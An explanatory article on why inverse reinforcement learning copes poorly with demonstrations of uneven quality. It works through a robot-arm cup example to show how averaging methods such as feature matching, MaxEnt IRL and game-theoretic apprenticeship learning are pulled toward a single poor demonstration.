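# Why inverse reinforcement learning struggles when demonstration quality varies widely, and what to do about it

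## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about its demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a group of machine-learning methods that infer what someone wants from examples of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. IRL instead starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 and, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), had two uses in mind. The first was to find out what people and animals find rewarding, if reinforcement learning is a fair model of how they learn. The second was to give the recovered reward function to a program that must do the same job. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*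 (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for interest in the second use, that hand-written costs and rewards often work badly on complicated tasks such as driving.

While a robot arm tries to carry a full cup across a table, the arm and the cup are always in some state (where the joints are, how fast they are moving, how far the cup tilts). The arm takes an action, here a command to its motors, that leads to the next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. A demonstration is one recorded attempt at the task. It is also called a trajectory because it is a sequence of states and actions. The demonstrator is whoever produced it, either a person at the controls or another program.

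Papers on uneven demonstrations often speak of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed, so that less is better. A common simplification, which goes back to Ng and Russell, makes the cost of a trajectory a weighted sum:

cost = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + w_K × f_K

Each f is a cost feature, a quantity summed over the whole attempt, such as time taken or jerkiness. Each w is a cost weight, which sets how much that feature matters. Shah and colleagues' features for a simulated moon lander included the squares of the craft's position, speed and tilt. The engineer usually supplies the features, and IRL has to find the weights.

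Recorded behaviour alone does not determine the reward weights. If every weight is zero, all trajectories have the same cost and any demonstration is optimal. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes this degenerate solution as a well-known problem for the field. Ng and Russell's original remedy was to choose a reward function under which the expert beats every alternative policy by a margin. This assumes that the demonstration is clearly the best option, but as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the features always miss something the expert cared about.

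### Copying actions and inferring aims

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to learn from demonstrations than IRL. It treats them as labelled examples and trains a policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each state. In its simplest form, it minimises the squared difference between predicted and recorded actions. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), its advantages are that it needs no reward function, requires no knowledge of how the environment works, and takes little computation. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) contrast asking "how" an expert solves a task, as in cloning, with asking "why" the expert behaves that way, as in IRL.

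Cloning has two weaknesses. First, small errors compound, because a slightly wrong action leads to a state that no demonstrator visited, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Second, a clone has little room to improve on its examples. According to Ziebart and colleagues, when several noisy demonstrators supply the data, a clone can do no better than choose the action that most of them chose. If three of four operators pause halfway across the table, the clone will learn to pause too.

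Once IRL has a reward function, a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy that scores well on it, which usually requires a simulator or access to the real environment. The resulting policy need not resemble any recording. A learner that has inferred the operators' goal can find its own way to achieve it, which may be better than any of theirs, and can do so again when the table is longer or the cup is heavier. This should make IRL well suited to uneven data, but it learns the reward weights from the same uneven recordings.

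### One cost function, nearly minimised

To get from behaviour to weights, IRL needs a premise that connects the two. The standard premise is that all the demonstrations answer to one cost function, whose weights are fixed though unknown to the learner, and that each demonstration comes close to the lowest cost achievable under those weights. The amount by which a demonstration costs more than the behaviour the learner would produce is its suboptimality. For a given set of weights it comes to

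suboptimality = Σ w_k × (f_k of the demonstration − f_k of the learner's behaviour)

with the sum running over all the features. If the learner knew the true weights and behaved optimally, the premise would make this number small for every recording in the dataset.

Papers word the assumption about demonstrations differently. Shah and colleagues write of demonstrations close to optimal under a fixed, unknown cost function. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write of a single optimal demonstrator. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, object that standard methods treat a mixed dataset as if one expert policy had generated all of it, and so learn the faults of the weaker demonstrators.

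The assumption may be roughly true for recordings of one practised operator. Kim and colleagues say it fails elsewhere because demonstrators have limited skill or resources, or because the data are corrupted. Their examples include robot operators of differing proficiency and large language models, whose training commonly relies on human raters who are imperfect and differ from one another.

A method that drops the assumption of near-optimal demonstrations has to replace it with other knowledge, such as a ranking of the demonstrations or a bound on how bad each one is. This is because, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018, it is generally impossible to infer both a demonstrator's reward function and their behaviour model, which describes how a person gets from wanting something to acting. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this result as its starting constraint.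 For example, a player who crashes a moon lander may have been trying to land it or may have meant to crash it, and the recording fits both accounts.

### Carelessness, lack of skill and different aims

Demonstrations of one task differ for several reasons, and some of those reasons have nothing to do with quality.

The simplest case is careless or noisy execution, where the demonstrator knows what to do but makes mistakes in doing it. Ziebart and colleagues attribute part of the variation in human demonstrations, even those of experts, to imprecise hand-eye coordination. These errors tend to scatter around a good trajectory.

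Lower skill also shows when a beginner controlling a robot arm hesitates, takes an indirect path, or lets go of the object and grasps it again. *AWLS* (2026) gives these examples, but it created its own poor demonstrations by adding random disturbances, each correlated with the one before, to the actions of a well-trained program. It acknowledges that this reproduces only noisy execution, since the disturbances average out to zero while a beginner's detours do not. Similarly, Ziebart and colleagues observed in 2022 that researchers had tested earlier methods for demonstrations of varying quality almost exclusively on computer-generated data. When the poor demonstrations are just good ones with noise added, success is weak evidence that a method can cope with beginners.

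Demonstrations can also differ because the demonstrators have different aims. Suppose one operator moves the cup fast because guests are waiting, and another moves it slowly to avoid staining a white carpet. Their recordings will differ, but both operators may be excellent and neither recording is worse. Kim and colleagues describe demonstrators who are equally good but specialise in different tasks, so ranking them makes no sense. Ziebart and colleagues go further and let the true cost weights change from one demonstration to the next. They consider this more realistic than fixed weights because a demonstrator may be reacting to things that the learner's model leaves out.

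In practice the categories overlap. Satisficing theory, which Shah and colleagues take from Herbert Simon's 1956 work, holds that people facing a hard decision search only until they find an acceptable option. A novice who sets the lander down slowly and jerkily, but without crashing, may be satisfied with that result, so it is hard to tell whether the demonstration reflects low skill or a modest aim. The novice's standard may also rise with experience or fall with fatigue.

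The formal models do not remove the ambiguity between error and preference. Beliaev and Pedarsani describe each demonstrator by precision (how consistently the person picks the actions they rate highest) and accuracy (how close the person's idea of the reward is to the true one). Low precision is a reasonable stand-in for careless execution. Low accuracy could represent either a misjudgement or a legitimate preference, since the same term in the equation covers both, and it counts as an error only because the modeller has decided that one reward is the true one.

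A demonstration can also succeed for the person giving it but be a poor example for the learner. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. This may work for the operator, but a robot that imitates the grasp is prone to drop the spoon. According to the same paper, even human experts may struggle to pick out the unreliable demonstrations, because successful attempts differ by small degrees in approach angle, contact point and force.

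### How uneven recorded demonstrations are

For one of their experiments Shah and colleagues recorded non-expert players who steered the simulated moon lander with the joysticks of an Xbox controller. The game gives each landing a return, a total score that the researchers could see and the learner could not. Over 100 demonstrations the returns ran from −419 to 303, with a mean of 173. The standard deviation, which they report for held-out demonstrations with the same mean, was 118. The best landing therefore lies about one standard deviation above the mean and the worst about five below it. Most players did reasonably well, in other words, and a few attempts went very badly, a lopsided pattern that matters a good deal to any method that works with averages. (The recordings served to test a method that aims for behaviour acceptable to the demonstrator.)

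These figures measure quality only if the aim is to score well in the game. A player who wanted to land gently, however long it took, would have judged quality on a different scale.

The lander data do not separate one player from another, but a dataset from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) does. Six people used their smartphones to control simulated robot arms while watching a video stream in a browser. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"), and on most tasks each supplied 50 demonstrations. In Lift, the simplest task, the arm picks up a small cube. In Can, it moves a drinks can from one bin to another, and in Square, it fits a square nut onto a rod. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of time steps per demonstration.

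| Task | Better operators | Okay operators | Worse operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 72 ± 24 | 94 ± 30 | 145 ± 40 |
| Can | 143 ± 29 | 181 ± 47 | 304 ± 148 |
| Square | 185 ± 46 | 265 ± 78 | 357 ± 150 |

The inexperienced pair took about twice as long as the experienced pair on all three tasks. All 300 trajectories in each of these sets were successful, according to the documentation for robomimic, the collection in which the researchers released the data, so filtering out failed attempts would not remove the gap.

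The inexperienced operators were also far less consistent. On Can their standard deviation is five times that of the experienced pair, and a recording of theirs that is one standard deviation quicker than their average takes 156 steps, hardly more than the experienced operators' average of 143. Knowing who made a recording is thus only a rough guide to how good it is. (For some learning methods the worse operators' recordings turned out to be worth keeping.)

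Mandlekar and colleagues say that length is only a proxy for demonstration quality. A slow demonstration may be a careful one. They also mention missed grasps, noisy movement and differences in strategy, which a step count can't tell apart.

### The cup, with numbers

The arm with the cup makes an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that only two cost features matter, time and jerkiness, and that the arm can achieve exactly those behaviours for which time × jerkiness is at least 16. The number is invented, but the trade-off is familiar, since moving a full cup faster takes harder starts and stops.

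On a graph with time on the horizontal axis and jerkiness on the vertical axis, the achievable behaviours fill the area on and above a curve. The curve drops steeply from the left, bends at (4, 4) and flattens out to the right. It passes through (2, 8), where the arm is fast and rough, and (8, 2), where it is slow and smooth. This curve is the Pareto frontier, along which the arm can save time only by accepting more jerkiness, and vice versa.

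The cost weights determine which point on the frontier is optimal. With both weights equal to 1, the behaviour that minimises cost is (4, 4), at a cost of 8. If jerkiness counts four times as much as time, it is (8, 2). The best time in this example is 4 × √(weight on jerkiness ÷ weight on time), so learning the weights is equivalent to choosing a point on the frontier.

The dataset holds three good demonstrations and one poor one. The last two columns use weights of 1 and measure suboptimality against (4, 4).

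| Demonstration | Time | Jerkiness | Cost | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, slightly fast | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Good, balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Good, slightly smooth | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Poor | 21 | 5 | 26 | 18 |

The poor demonstration is exactly as smooth as the balanced one but takes more than four times as long. At a jerkiness of 5, the time on the frontier is 3.2, so the poor demonstration wastes nearly 18 units of time.

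A difference in aims would move a skilled demonstrator along the frontier, towards (2, 8) or (8, 2), while carelessness or lack of skill moves a demonstration away from it, up or to the right. These are easy to tell apart here only because the example rules out further features. In a real dataset, an operator who took 21 units of time to steer the cup around a laptop would look just as poor as one who dithered.

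One behaviour Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every cost feature. The behaviour (4, 4) dominates all four demonstrations, since its time of 4 is below their times of 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 21, and its jerkiness of 4 is below their values of 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 5. It therefore costs less than each of them under any non-negative weights that are not all zero. The arm can achieve it because 4 × 4 is exactly 16. The behaviours that dominate all four demonstrations are the achievable ones with neither feature above 4.5. On the frontier, their times range from about 3.6 to 4.5.

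## How fitting the average sacrifices the best demonstrations

With only the three good demonstrations from the cup example, standard IRL leads to (4, 4), the behaviour that beats all four recordings on both time and jerkiness. Adding the poor demonstration makes the arm slower than in any of the good ones. This happens even when training works correctly, because these methods look for the weights that fit the demonstrations best on average, and the average includes the poor demonstration.

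They measure fit by suboptimality, each demonstration's extra cost over the learner's behaviour. A small value means that the weights go a long way towards explaining why the demonstrator acted as they did. Suppose that the cost weights must add up to 1. This loses nothing, because only their ratio affects which behaviour is cheapest, and it rules out the useless answer in which all weights are zero. With weights of ½ each and the learner at (4, 4), each good demonstration has a suboptimality of 1 and the poor one has 9. (These are half the earlier values, which used weights of 1.)

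### Feature matching

The idea behind most of these methods is feature matching, which Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as a way round the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They stopped trying to find the right one. A learner can do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the demonstrator's weights, they showed, as long as its features are the same on average. Cost is a weighted sum of features, so

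if the learner's expected f_k = the demonstrations' average f_k for every feature k,

then the learner's expected cost = the demonstrations' average cost

for any weights at all. An approximate match is enough for an approximate guarantee. If the learner's features lie within a distance ε of the demonstrations' average, its cost is within ε of theirs, for any weights whose sizes add up to no more than 1.

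Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when the widest margin falls to ε. An engineer can then pick a policy from the collection by inspection, or the program can mix the policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the demonstrator's.

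Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires only a demonstrator who is trying to optimise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding". It holds for poor demonstrators because it covers only the learner doing as well as they did on average. One of the 2004 experiments illustrates this. An author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nasty", which meant hitting as many other cars as possible. The nasty driving scored 0.117 on the collision feature, and the policy learned from it scored 0.133. The policy learned from the "nice" demonstration scored 0.0001.

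When demonstrations differ in quality, the learner has to match an average that may resemble none of them. The four cup demonstrations average (9, 5), though no operator took close to 9 units of time. With equal weights, that average has a cost of 7, while each good demonstration has a cost of 5 and the best achievable behaviour has a cost of 4. If a learner matched the average features perfectly, its behaviour would have a cost 40% higher than that of any of the three good operators.

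The learner could also match the demonstrators' average features by mixing very different behaviours. Suppose the arm rushes across the table at (2, 8) in 58% of its runs and crawls at about (18.7, 0.86) in the rest. Its features average (9, 5), so the guarantee holds, but in the fast runs it is jerkier than any demonstrator. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that when the demonstrations are suboptimal, the learner needs a mixture of policies to match their features, and many different mixtures will do.

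### Maximum entropy IRL

Their solution was to choose, among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the average features, the one with the highest entropy. This is the most spread-out distribution that still satisfies the constraint, so it expresses no preference beyond what the constraint demands. When actions have predictable results, it has a simple form:

P(trajectory) = exp(−cost of the trajectory) ÷ Z(w)

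Z(w) is the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. The overall size of the weights represents how precise the demonstrators are, because scaling up all the weights makes high-cost trajectories rarer.

Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) IRL then picks the weights that make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the average of −log P over the demonstrations:

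loss(w) = w₁ × f̄₁ + … + w_K × f̄_K + log Z(w)

where f̄_k is the demonstrations' average on feature k. The individual demonstrations have dropped out of the formula. Four identical recordings at (9, 5) would produce exactly the same weights as three good recordings and one very poor one. Any evidence in the dataset that some demonstrations are better than others disappears when the program takes the average, before it has learned anything.

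The loss roughly measures how suboptimal the demonstrations are. Its first term is their average cost, and −log Z(w) acts as a softened version of the lowest achievable cost, so the loss is roughly the gap between the two.

To see how the weights change during learning, differentiate the loss. The first part contributes f̄_k. The derivative of log Z(w) is the sum of −f_k × exp(−cost) over all trajectories, divided by Z(w), which is minus the value of f_k that the model expects. The gradient is therefore the demonstrated features minus the expected features:

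∂loss ÷ ∂w_k = f̄_k − E[f_k]

If the demonstrators took longer on average than the model predicts, the gradient for time is positive, and the learner reduces the loss by lowering the weight on time. Learning stops when the gradient reaches zero. At that point the expected features equal the demonstrated ones, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies again.

This gradient is also an average, to which each demonstration contributes its own f_k minus E[f_k]. The contribution grows in proportion to the demonstration's distance from the expected features, without limit. Good demonstrations tend to lie near the expected features, so they contribute little. As a rough illustration, suppose the learner is at (4, 4). The good demonstrations exceed its time by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a total of 3, while the poor one exceeds it by 17.

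With weights of 1, the poor demonstration has a cost 16 higher than each good one, so the model treats it as nearly nine million times less likely, yet it makes up a quarter of the dataset. The learner can raise its probability by shrinking both weights, as though all the operators were sloppy, or by shrinking the weight on time relative to the weight on jerkiness, as though time hardly mattered. Only a change in the ratio affects which behaviour has the lowest cost, but the best fit generally involves some of both.

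Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on what the weights are for. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues used the method to predict the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of GPS data. The most likely routes under their model shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took. For predicting routes, the average driver is the right target, including any bad habits. Even so, the researchers first discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too roundabout or too noisy.

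A robot arm should do better than its average operator. The usual approach is to learn the weights with MaxEnt IRL and then run the optimal trajectory under those weights, which is also the model's most probable one. This removes random errors and can produce behaviour better than any demonstration, but it works less well when the errors don't fit the model's assumptions. According to Ziebart and colleagues in 2022, outliers that violate the exponential noise model can shift the most probable trajectory a long way. When they tried the method on human recordings of cursor movements, its behaviour Pareto dominated only half of the held-out demonstrations. More recently, Kim and colleagues note that even a version of MaxEnt IRL with a separate noise level for each demonstrator still optimises one global objective over all the demonstrations.

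### Three good demonstrations against one poor one

The cup example shows the size of the effect. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the noise model and let the learner choose the weights that minimise average suboptimality directly. Call the weight on time w, so that the weight on jerkiness is 1 − w. The cheapest point on the frontier has a time of 4 × √((1 − w) ÷ w) and a cost of 8 × √(w × (1 − w)), which gives

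average suboptimality = w × average time + (1 − w) × average jerkiness − 8 × √(w × (1 − w))

The three good demonstrations average (5, 5), so the first two terms add up to 5 for any w. The expression is smallest at w = ½, where it equals 1, and the learner's behavior is (4, 4).

With the poor demonstration included, the average is (9, 5). The expression becomes 5 + 4w − 8 × √(w × (1 − w)), which is smallest at w ≈ 0.276. The learner now weights jerkiness 2.6 times as heavily as time, and the behaviour that minimises the weighted sum is about (6.47, 2.47).

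| | Weights from the good demonstrations | Weights from all four |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on time, on jerkiness | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.276, 0.724 |
| Learned behaviour (time, jerkiness) | (4, 4) | (6.47, 2.47) |
| Suboptimality: good, slightly fast | 1 | 1.65 |
| Suboptimality: good, balanced | 1 | 1.42 |
| Suboptimality: good, slightly smooth | 1 | 1.20 |
| Suboptimality: poor | 9 | 5.84 |
| Average over the good three | 1 | 1.42 |
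| Average over all four | 3 | 2.53 |

The new weights reduce average suboptimality, the learner's objective, from 3 to 2.53. All of the improvement comes from the poor demonstration. The weights fit every good demonstration less well than before, and the fit worsens most for the fastest operator.

Some sacrifice of this kind was inevitable. Weights of ½ minimise the average suboptimality of the good demonstrations, and a function is flat at its minimum, so a small step away from those weights barely raises that average. The same step lowers the poor demonstration's suboptimality in proportion to the step's size. The learner keeps adjusting the weights until the next step would raise the good demonstrations' total suboptimality by as much as it would lower the poor one's.

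Because the weights add up to 1, they respond to each demonstration's excess time minus its excess jerkiness, both measured relative to the learner. At (4, 4), the good demonstrations have differences of −1, 0 and 1, which cancel out, leaving the poor one's difference of 16. At (6.47, 2.47), the good demonstrations have differences of −5, −4 and −3, which total −12 and balance the poor one's 12. The three good demonstrations together offset the poor one only after the learner has moved well away from them.

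The influence of a bad recording has no upper limit. If the poor operator had taken 41 units of time instead of 21, the average would be (14, 5) and the learned behaviour about (10.5, 1.5), which takes nearly twice as long as the slowest good demonstration. The direction of the error also matters, since errors that raised average time and jerkiness equally would leave the learner at (4, 4).

The poor operator wasted time without being any smoother than the balanced one. But the method assumes that all the demonstrations come close to minimising one cost function, so it treats slowness as a sign that the operator doesn't mind taking longer, not as a lack of skill. It therefore infers a preference for smoothness over speed that none of the four operators showed.

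How much harm this does depends on the true weights. If time and jerkiness matter equally, the learned behaviour has a cost of 4.47. That is still lower than the 5 of each good demonstration, but the learner has lost about half of the improvement it could have had. If time deserves 70% of the weight, the learned behaviour has a cost of 5.27, which is worse than all three good demonstrations (4.8, 5 and 5.2). The behaviour (4, 4) has a cost of 4 in both cases. It beats every demonstration whatever the weights, but the learned behaviour does so only for the poor demonstration. The dominated share, which is the fraction of demonstrations that the learned behaviour Pareto dominates, has therefore dropped from 100% to 25%.

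MaxEnt IRL itself would not give exactly (6.47, 2.47), because its noise model also depends on the number of trajectories at each level of cost. If trajectories were spread evenly over the achievable area, the lowest-cost behaviour under its weights would be about (5.4, 3.0). This shift is smaller but in the same direction, and the arm would still be slower than in two of the three good demonstrations.

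### Maximum margin planning and adversarial imitation

Other ways of fitting the demonstrations change how much a poor one counts, but they do not remove its influence. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006), developed for mobile robots, looks for weights under which each demonstration scores higher than every alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. When a demonstration falls short of its margin, the method adds a penalty equal to the shortfall or its square. It minimises the average penalty plus a term that keeps the weights small. Without the margin, the shortfall would equal the demonstration's suboptimality.

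The choice between the plain and the squared penalty matters a good deal when demonstration quality varies. Under the plain penalty, a demonstration's pull on the weights is again the difference between its features and the learner's. Squaring multiplies that pull by the shortfall, so a bad demonstration pulls harder both because its features are far from the learner's and because its shortfall is large. With equal weights, and leaving out the margin, the poor cup demonstration has nine times the shortfall of each good one, so squaring would multiply its already large pull by a factor nine times as large as theirs.

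Ratliff and colleagues used the squared penalty in their 2006 experiments but scaled it down for longer paths. This would soften the effect of a slow demonstration, though it would do nothing about one that is quick and rough. Their demonstrations were paths across maps. In one test, the teacher kept to the roads in one example and hid among the trees in another. The program learned from each separately, so the test is little evidence of what happens when good and bad demonstrations are mixed. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2022 that if the demonstrations are noisy enough, maximum margin planning can fall back on the useless solution in which every weight is zero.

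Adversarial imitation tries to match the demonstrators' occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. This captures much more than a handful of averages. A classifier learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrators', while the learner trains until the classifier can no longer do so. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the objective as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, with a bonus for randomness in the policy.

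This is closely related to IRL. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon showed that IRL is the dual of an occupancy-matching problem, in which the costs penalise any mismatch between the learner and the expert. On this view, running IRL and then optimising the resulting cost function amounts to looking for a policy with the expert's occupancy measure.

That is a sensible aim when there is one expert, but with a pooled dataset the target is a mixture. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes each demonstrator's data as part optimal and part suboptimal, in proportions that depend on the demonstrator's expertise. Pooling averages these proportions, weighted by how much data each demonstrator supplied. A learner that matched the pooled data perfectly would therefore act badly as often as the demonstrators did in that data.

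Here a poor demonstration's influence depends on its share of the data. It does not keep growing as the demonstration gets worse, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence has a maximum value. But a slow demonstration can make up a large share of the data because it lasts longer. The poor operator recorded only one of the four cup demonstrations, but it took 21 of the 36 units of time. If an engineer cuts the recordings into equal time steps and pools them, 58% of the training data come from the worst recording.

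### Beating the average instead of matching it

Syed and Schapire proposed aiming higher than the average in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). They observed that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee works in both directions, since a learner that matches an expert will do almost as well "but also almost as badly". They replaced it with a guarantee that the learner will do at least as well as the expert, and possibly much better.

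To get there they treat learning as a game between two players. The learner chooses a behaviour and an opponent chooses the weights, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. The learner tries to maximise its advantage over the demonstrations' average, and the opponent tries to minimise it:

value = max over behaviours of min over weights of Σ w_k × (f̄_k − f_k of the learner's behaviour)

The opponent represents the learner's uncertainty about the true weights. A behaviour that does well against the worst possible weights must also do well against the true ones. The game's value can't be negative, because whatever weights the opponent chooses, the best available behaviour does at least as well as the average demonstration.

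Their algorithm plays the game over many rounds. It starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. Then it compares that policy's features with the demonstrations' average, shifts weight towards the features on which the policy has the smallest advantage, and repeats. The final answer is a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which makes the algorithm much faster than Abbeel and Ng's.

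The approach requires knowing whether more of each feature is good or bad. Syed and Schapire suggest that anyone unsure about a feature should include it twice, once with its sign reversed. But doing this for every feature forces the value of the game to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating the average.

Where the signs are known, the improvement can be large. Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a driving simulator where the signs of the features marked speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit things, and had 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced that rate exactly, whereas the game-playing algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions. It drove the same way without any demonstrations, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from the signs of the features. With a fast demonstrator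 who was indifferent to collisions, the game-playing algorithm kept the speed and cut the collision rate from 1.1 per second to 0.5.

Each of these tests had one demonstrator at a time. With several demonstrators of different quality, the learner competes against their average, and the cup example shows what follows. The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's advantage is smallest. The learner therefore wants to make the smaller of two numbers as large as possible:

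9 − time and 5 − jerkiness

At (4, 4) the two advantages are 5 and 1, so the behaviour is worth only 1. The learner can do better by slowing down, which gives up some of its advantage in time to gain some in jerkiness. It keeps slowing down until the two advantages are equal, at (6.47, 2.47), where it beats the average by 2.53 on both features. On the graph, you reach this point by starting at the average (9, 5) and reducing time and jerkiness by equal amounts until you hit the frontier.

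This is the same point that minimising average suboptimality gave. The two agree because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of such a game does not depend on which player moves first. If the opponent chooses the weights first and the learner responds with the behaviour that is optimal under them, the learner's advantage is the average suboptimality of the demonstrations under those weights. The opponent therefore solves the same problem as the IRL learner, picking the weights that make this average smallest, here 0.276 and 0.724.

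The game guarantees an improvement over the average, but a poor demonstration makes the average easier to beat in some respects than in others. The poor operator took 21 units of time, which raised the average time from 5 to 9 but left the average jerkiness at 5. The learner therefore has a lot of time to spare and uses it to move more smoothly. In 2022, Ziebart and colleagues drew the general conclusion that when quality varies widely, neither matching nor beating the average ensures good performance relative to the best demonstrations.

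The learner passes up a better behaviour, (4, 4), which beats all four demonstrations by at least 0.5 on both features. Only the average demonstration enters the calculation, so the game assigns (4, 4) a value of 1 and instead selects a behaviour with a value of 2.53 that is slower than three of the four demonstrations.

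## When averaging is harmless, and how to check

Averaging fails on the cup data because one operator wasted a lot of time and nobody erred in the opposite direction. Averaging works better on many other datasets. If the demonstrators differ only slightly, and in all directions, their average is close to the best behaviour, and discarding recordings mostly throws away information.

### Teachers who nearly agree

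In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) prove that averaging can be close to optimal. Their teachers share one true set of weights, but each behaves optimally for a private version with independent random noise added. The learner sees one trajectory from each teacher and has to do well by the true weights. As a reason to expect such teachers, the researchers cite John Rawls's analogy between morality and grammar, in which people may share the same moral rules but apply them imperfectly, as speakers do with the rules of their language.

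They compare the learner with a uniform mixture, which picks a teacher at random at the start of each run and copies that teacher to the end. By Abbeel and Ng's argument, a learner that matches the teachers' average features does about as well as this mixture, given enough teachers. The number of teachers the guarantee requires is conservative. With two features, a discount factor γ of 0.95 (each step's reward counts 5% less than the one before) and a tolerance of one unit of reward, it is over 200,000 for 95% confidence.

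If the noise is small, the mixture is itself nearly optimal. By their own weights, teachers rate their own behaviour at least as highly as the truly best one. It can therefore be worse under the true weights only to the extent that the two sets of weights differ:

teacher's extra true cost ≤ Σ (teacher's w_k − true w_k) × (f_k of the best behaviour − f_k of the teacher's)

Suppose that each of d features stays between −1 and 1 at every step, and that the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The argument then gives

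mixture's expected shortfall ≤ 2 × d × σ ÷ (1 − γ)

Halving the disagreement between teachers halves the bound. The bound does not depend on the number of teachers, so more data will not close the gap, and a mixture of slightly misguided teachers will remain slightly misguided.

In the cup example, three skilled operators might put weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on time, around a true value of 0.5. Their behaviours are (4.90, 3.27), (4, 4) and (3.27, 4.90), all on the frontier, and average about (4.05, 4.05). That average is only 1.4% worse than the best behaviour, (4, 4). A learner that fits weights to the average and then acts optimally reaches (4, 4) exactly, because average time equals average jerkiness and so the fitted weights are equal.

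The poor operator does not fit this model, which lets teachers disagree about what matters but assumes each makes no mistakes in acting on it. No weights make (21, 5) optimal, because the arm can be just as smooth in 3.2 units of time.

In one of the 2021 experiments, 50 simulated teachers steered a boat around a grid whose squares had ten random features. Noothigattu and colleagues found that an IRL learner and the uniform mixture earned almost identical rewards at every noise level. The mixture earned 14.27 at σ = 0.5 and 9.84 at σ = 1. The bound allows a shortfall of 200 at σ = 0.5, so it is more useful for judging how losses grow than how large they are.

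The researchers also prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to beat the mixture. They construct a choice between three options in which the noise leads exactly a third of the teachers to pick each one. Three different sets of true weights produce this same split, but each makes a different option the best. A learner given only the split cannot identify the true weights, so under at least one set of weights it will do no better than copying a random teacher.

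This result concerns one contrived task, and the same paper shows how to do better in some others. In one test, three options have the features (1, 1), (2, −δ) and (−δ, 2). Higher values are better and the true weights are equal, so the even option is best by δ. When δ is small, teachers choose the even option only if their noisy weights are nearly equal, and most prefer one of the lopsided options. With the noise level σ at 1, the most popular choice was wrong whenever δ was below about 1. But even at some values of δ well below that, an algorithm that estimated the true weights from the proportion of teachers choosing each option found the best option in every run. It could do this because the researchers had given it a model of the teachers' noise.

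### Outplaying the teachers

In chess, on the other hand, the majority is often right. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on records of online games between players rated below a set limit. The networks learned to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules or a reward for good moves. The researchers call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms every expert who produced its data.

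Whether a model outperforms the players it learned from depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples moves according to the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001.

At a temperature of 1, the models could not have outplayed the best player they learned from, even with perfect training. A perfect imitator makes each move as often as the pool of players does, so its expected score is the average of theirs. The same is true of a learner that exactly matches average features. Always playing the most likely move acts as a vote among the players instead. Suppose that every player finds the best move 30% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 20 worse moves, each played 3.5%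 of the time. An imitator would also play the best move 30% of the time, while the vote would choose it every time. In IRL, the nearest equivalent is to learn weights with MaxEnt IRL and then run the single trajectory with the highest learned reward.

The gain came mainly from a few positions. Across 100 games, playing the likeliest move raised the 1000-rated model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and that these blunders vary from player to player.

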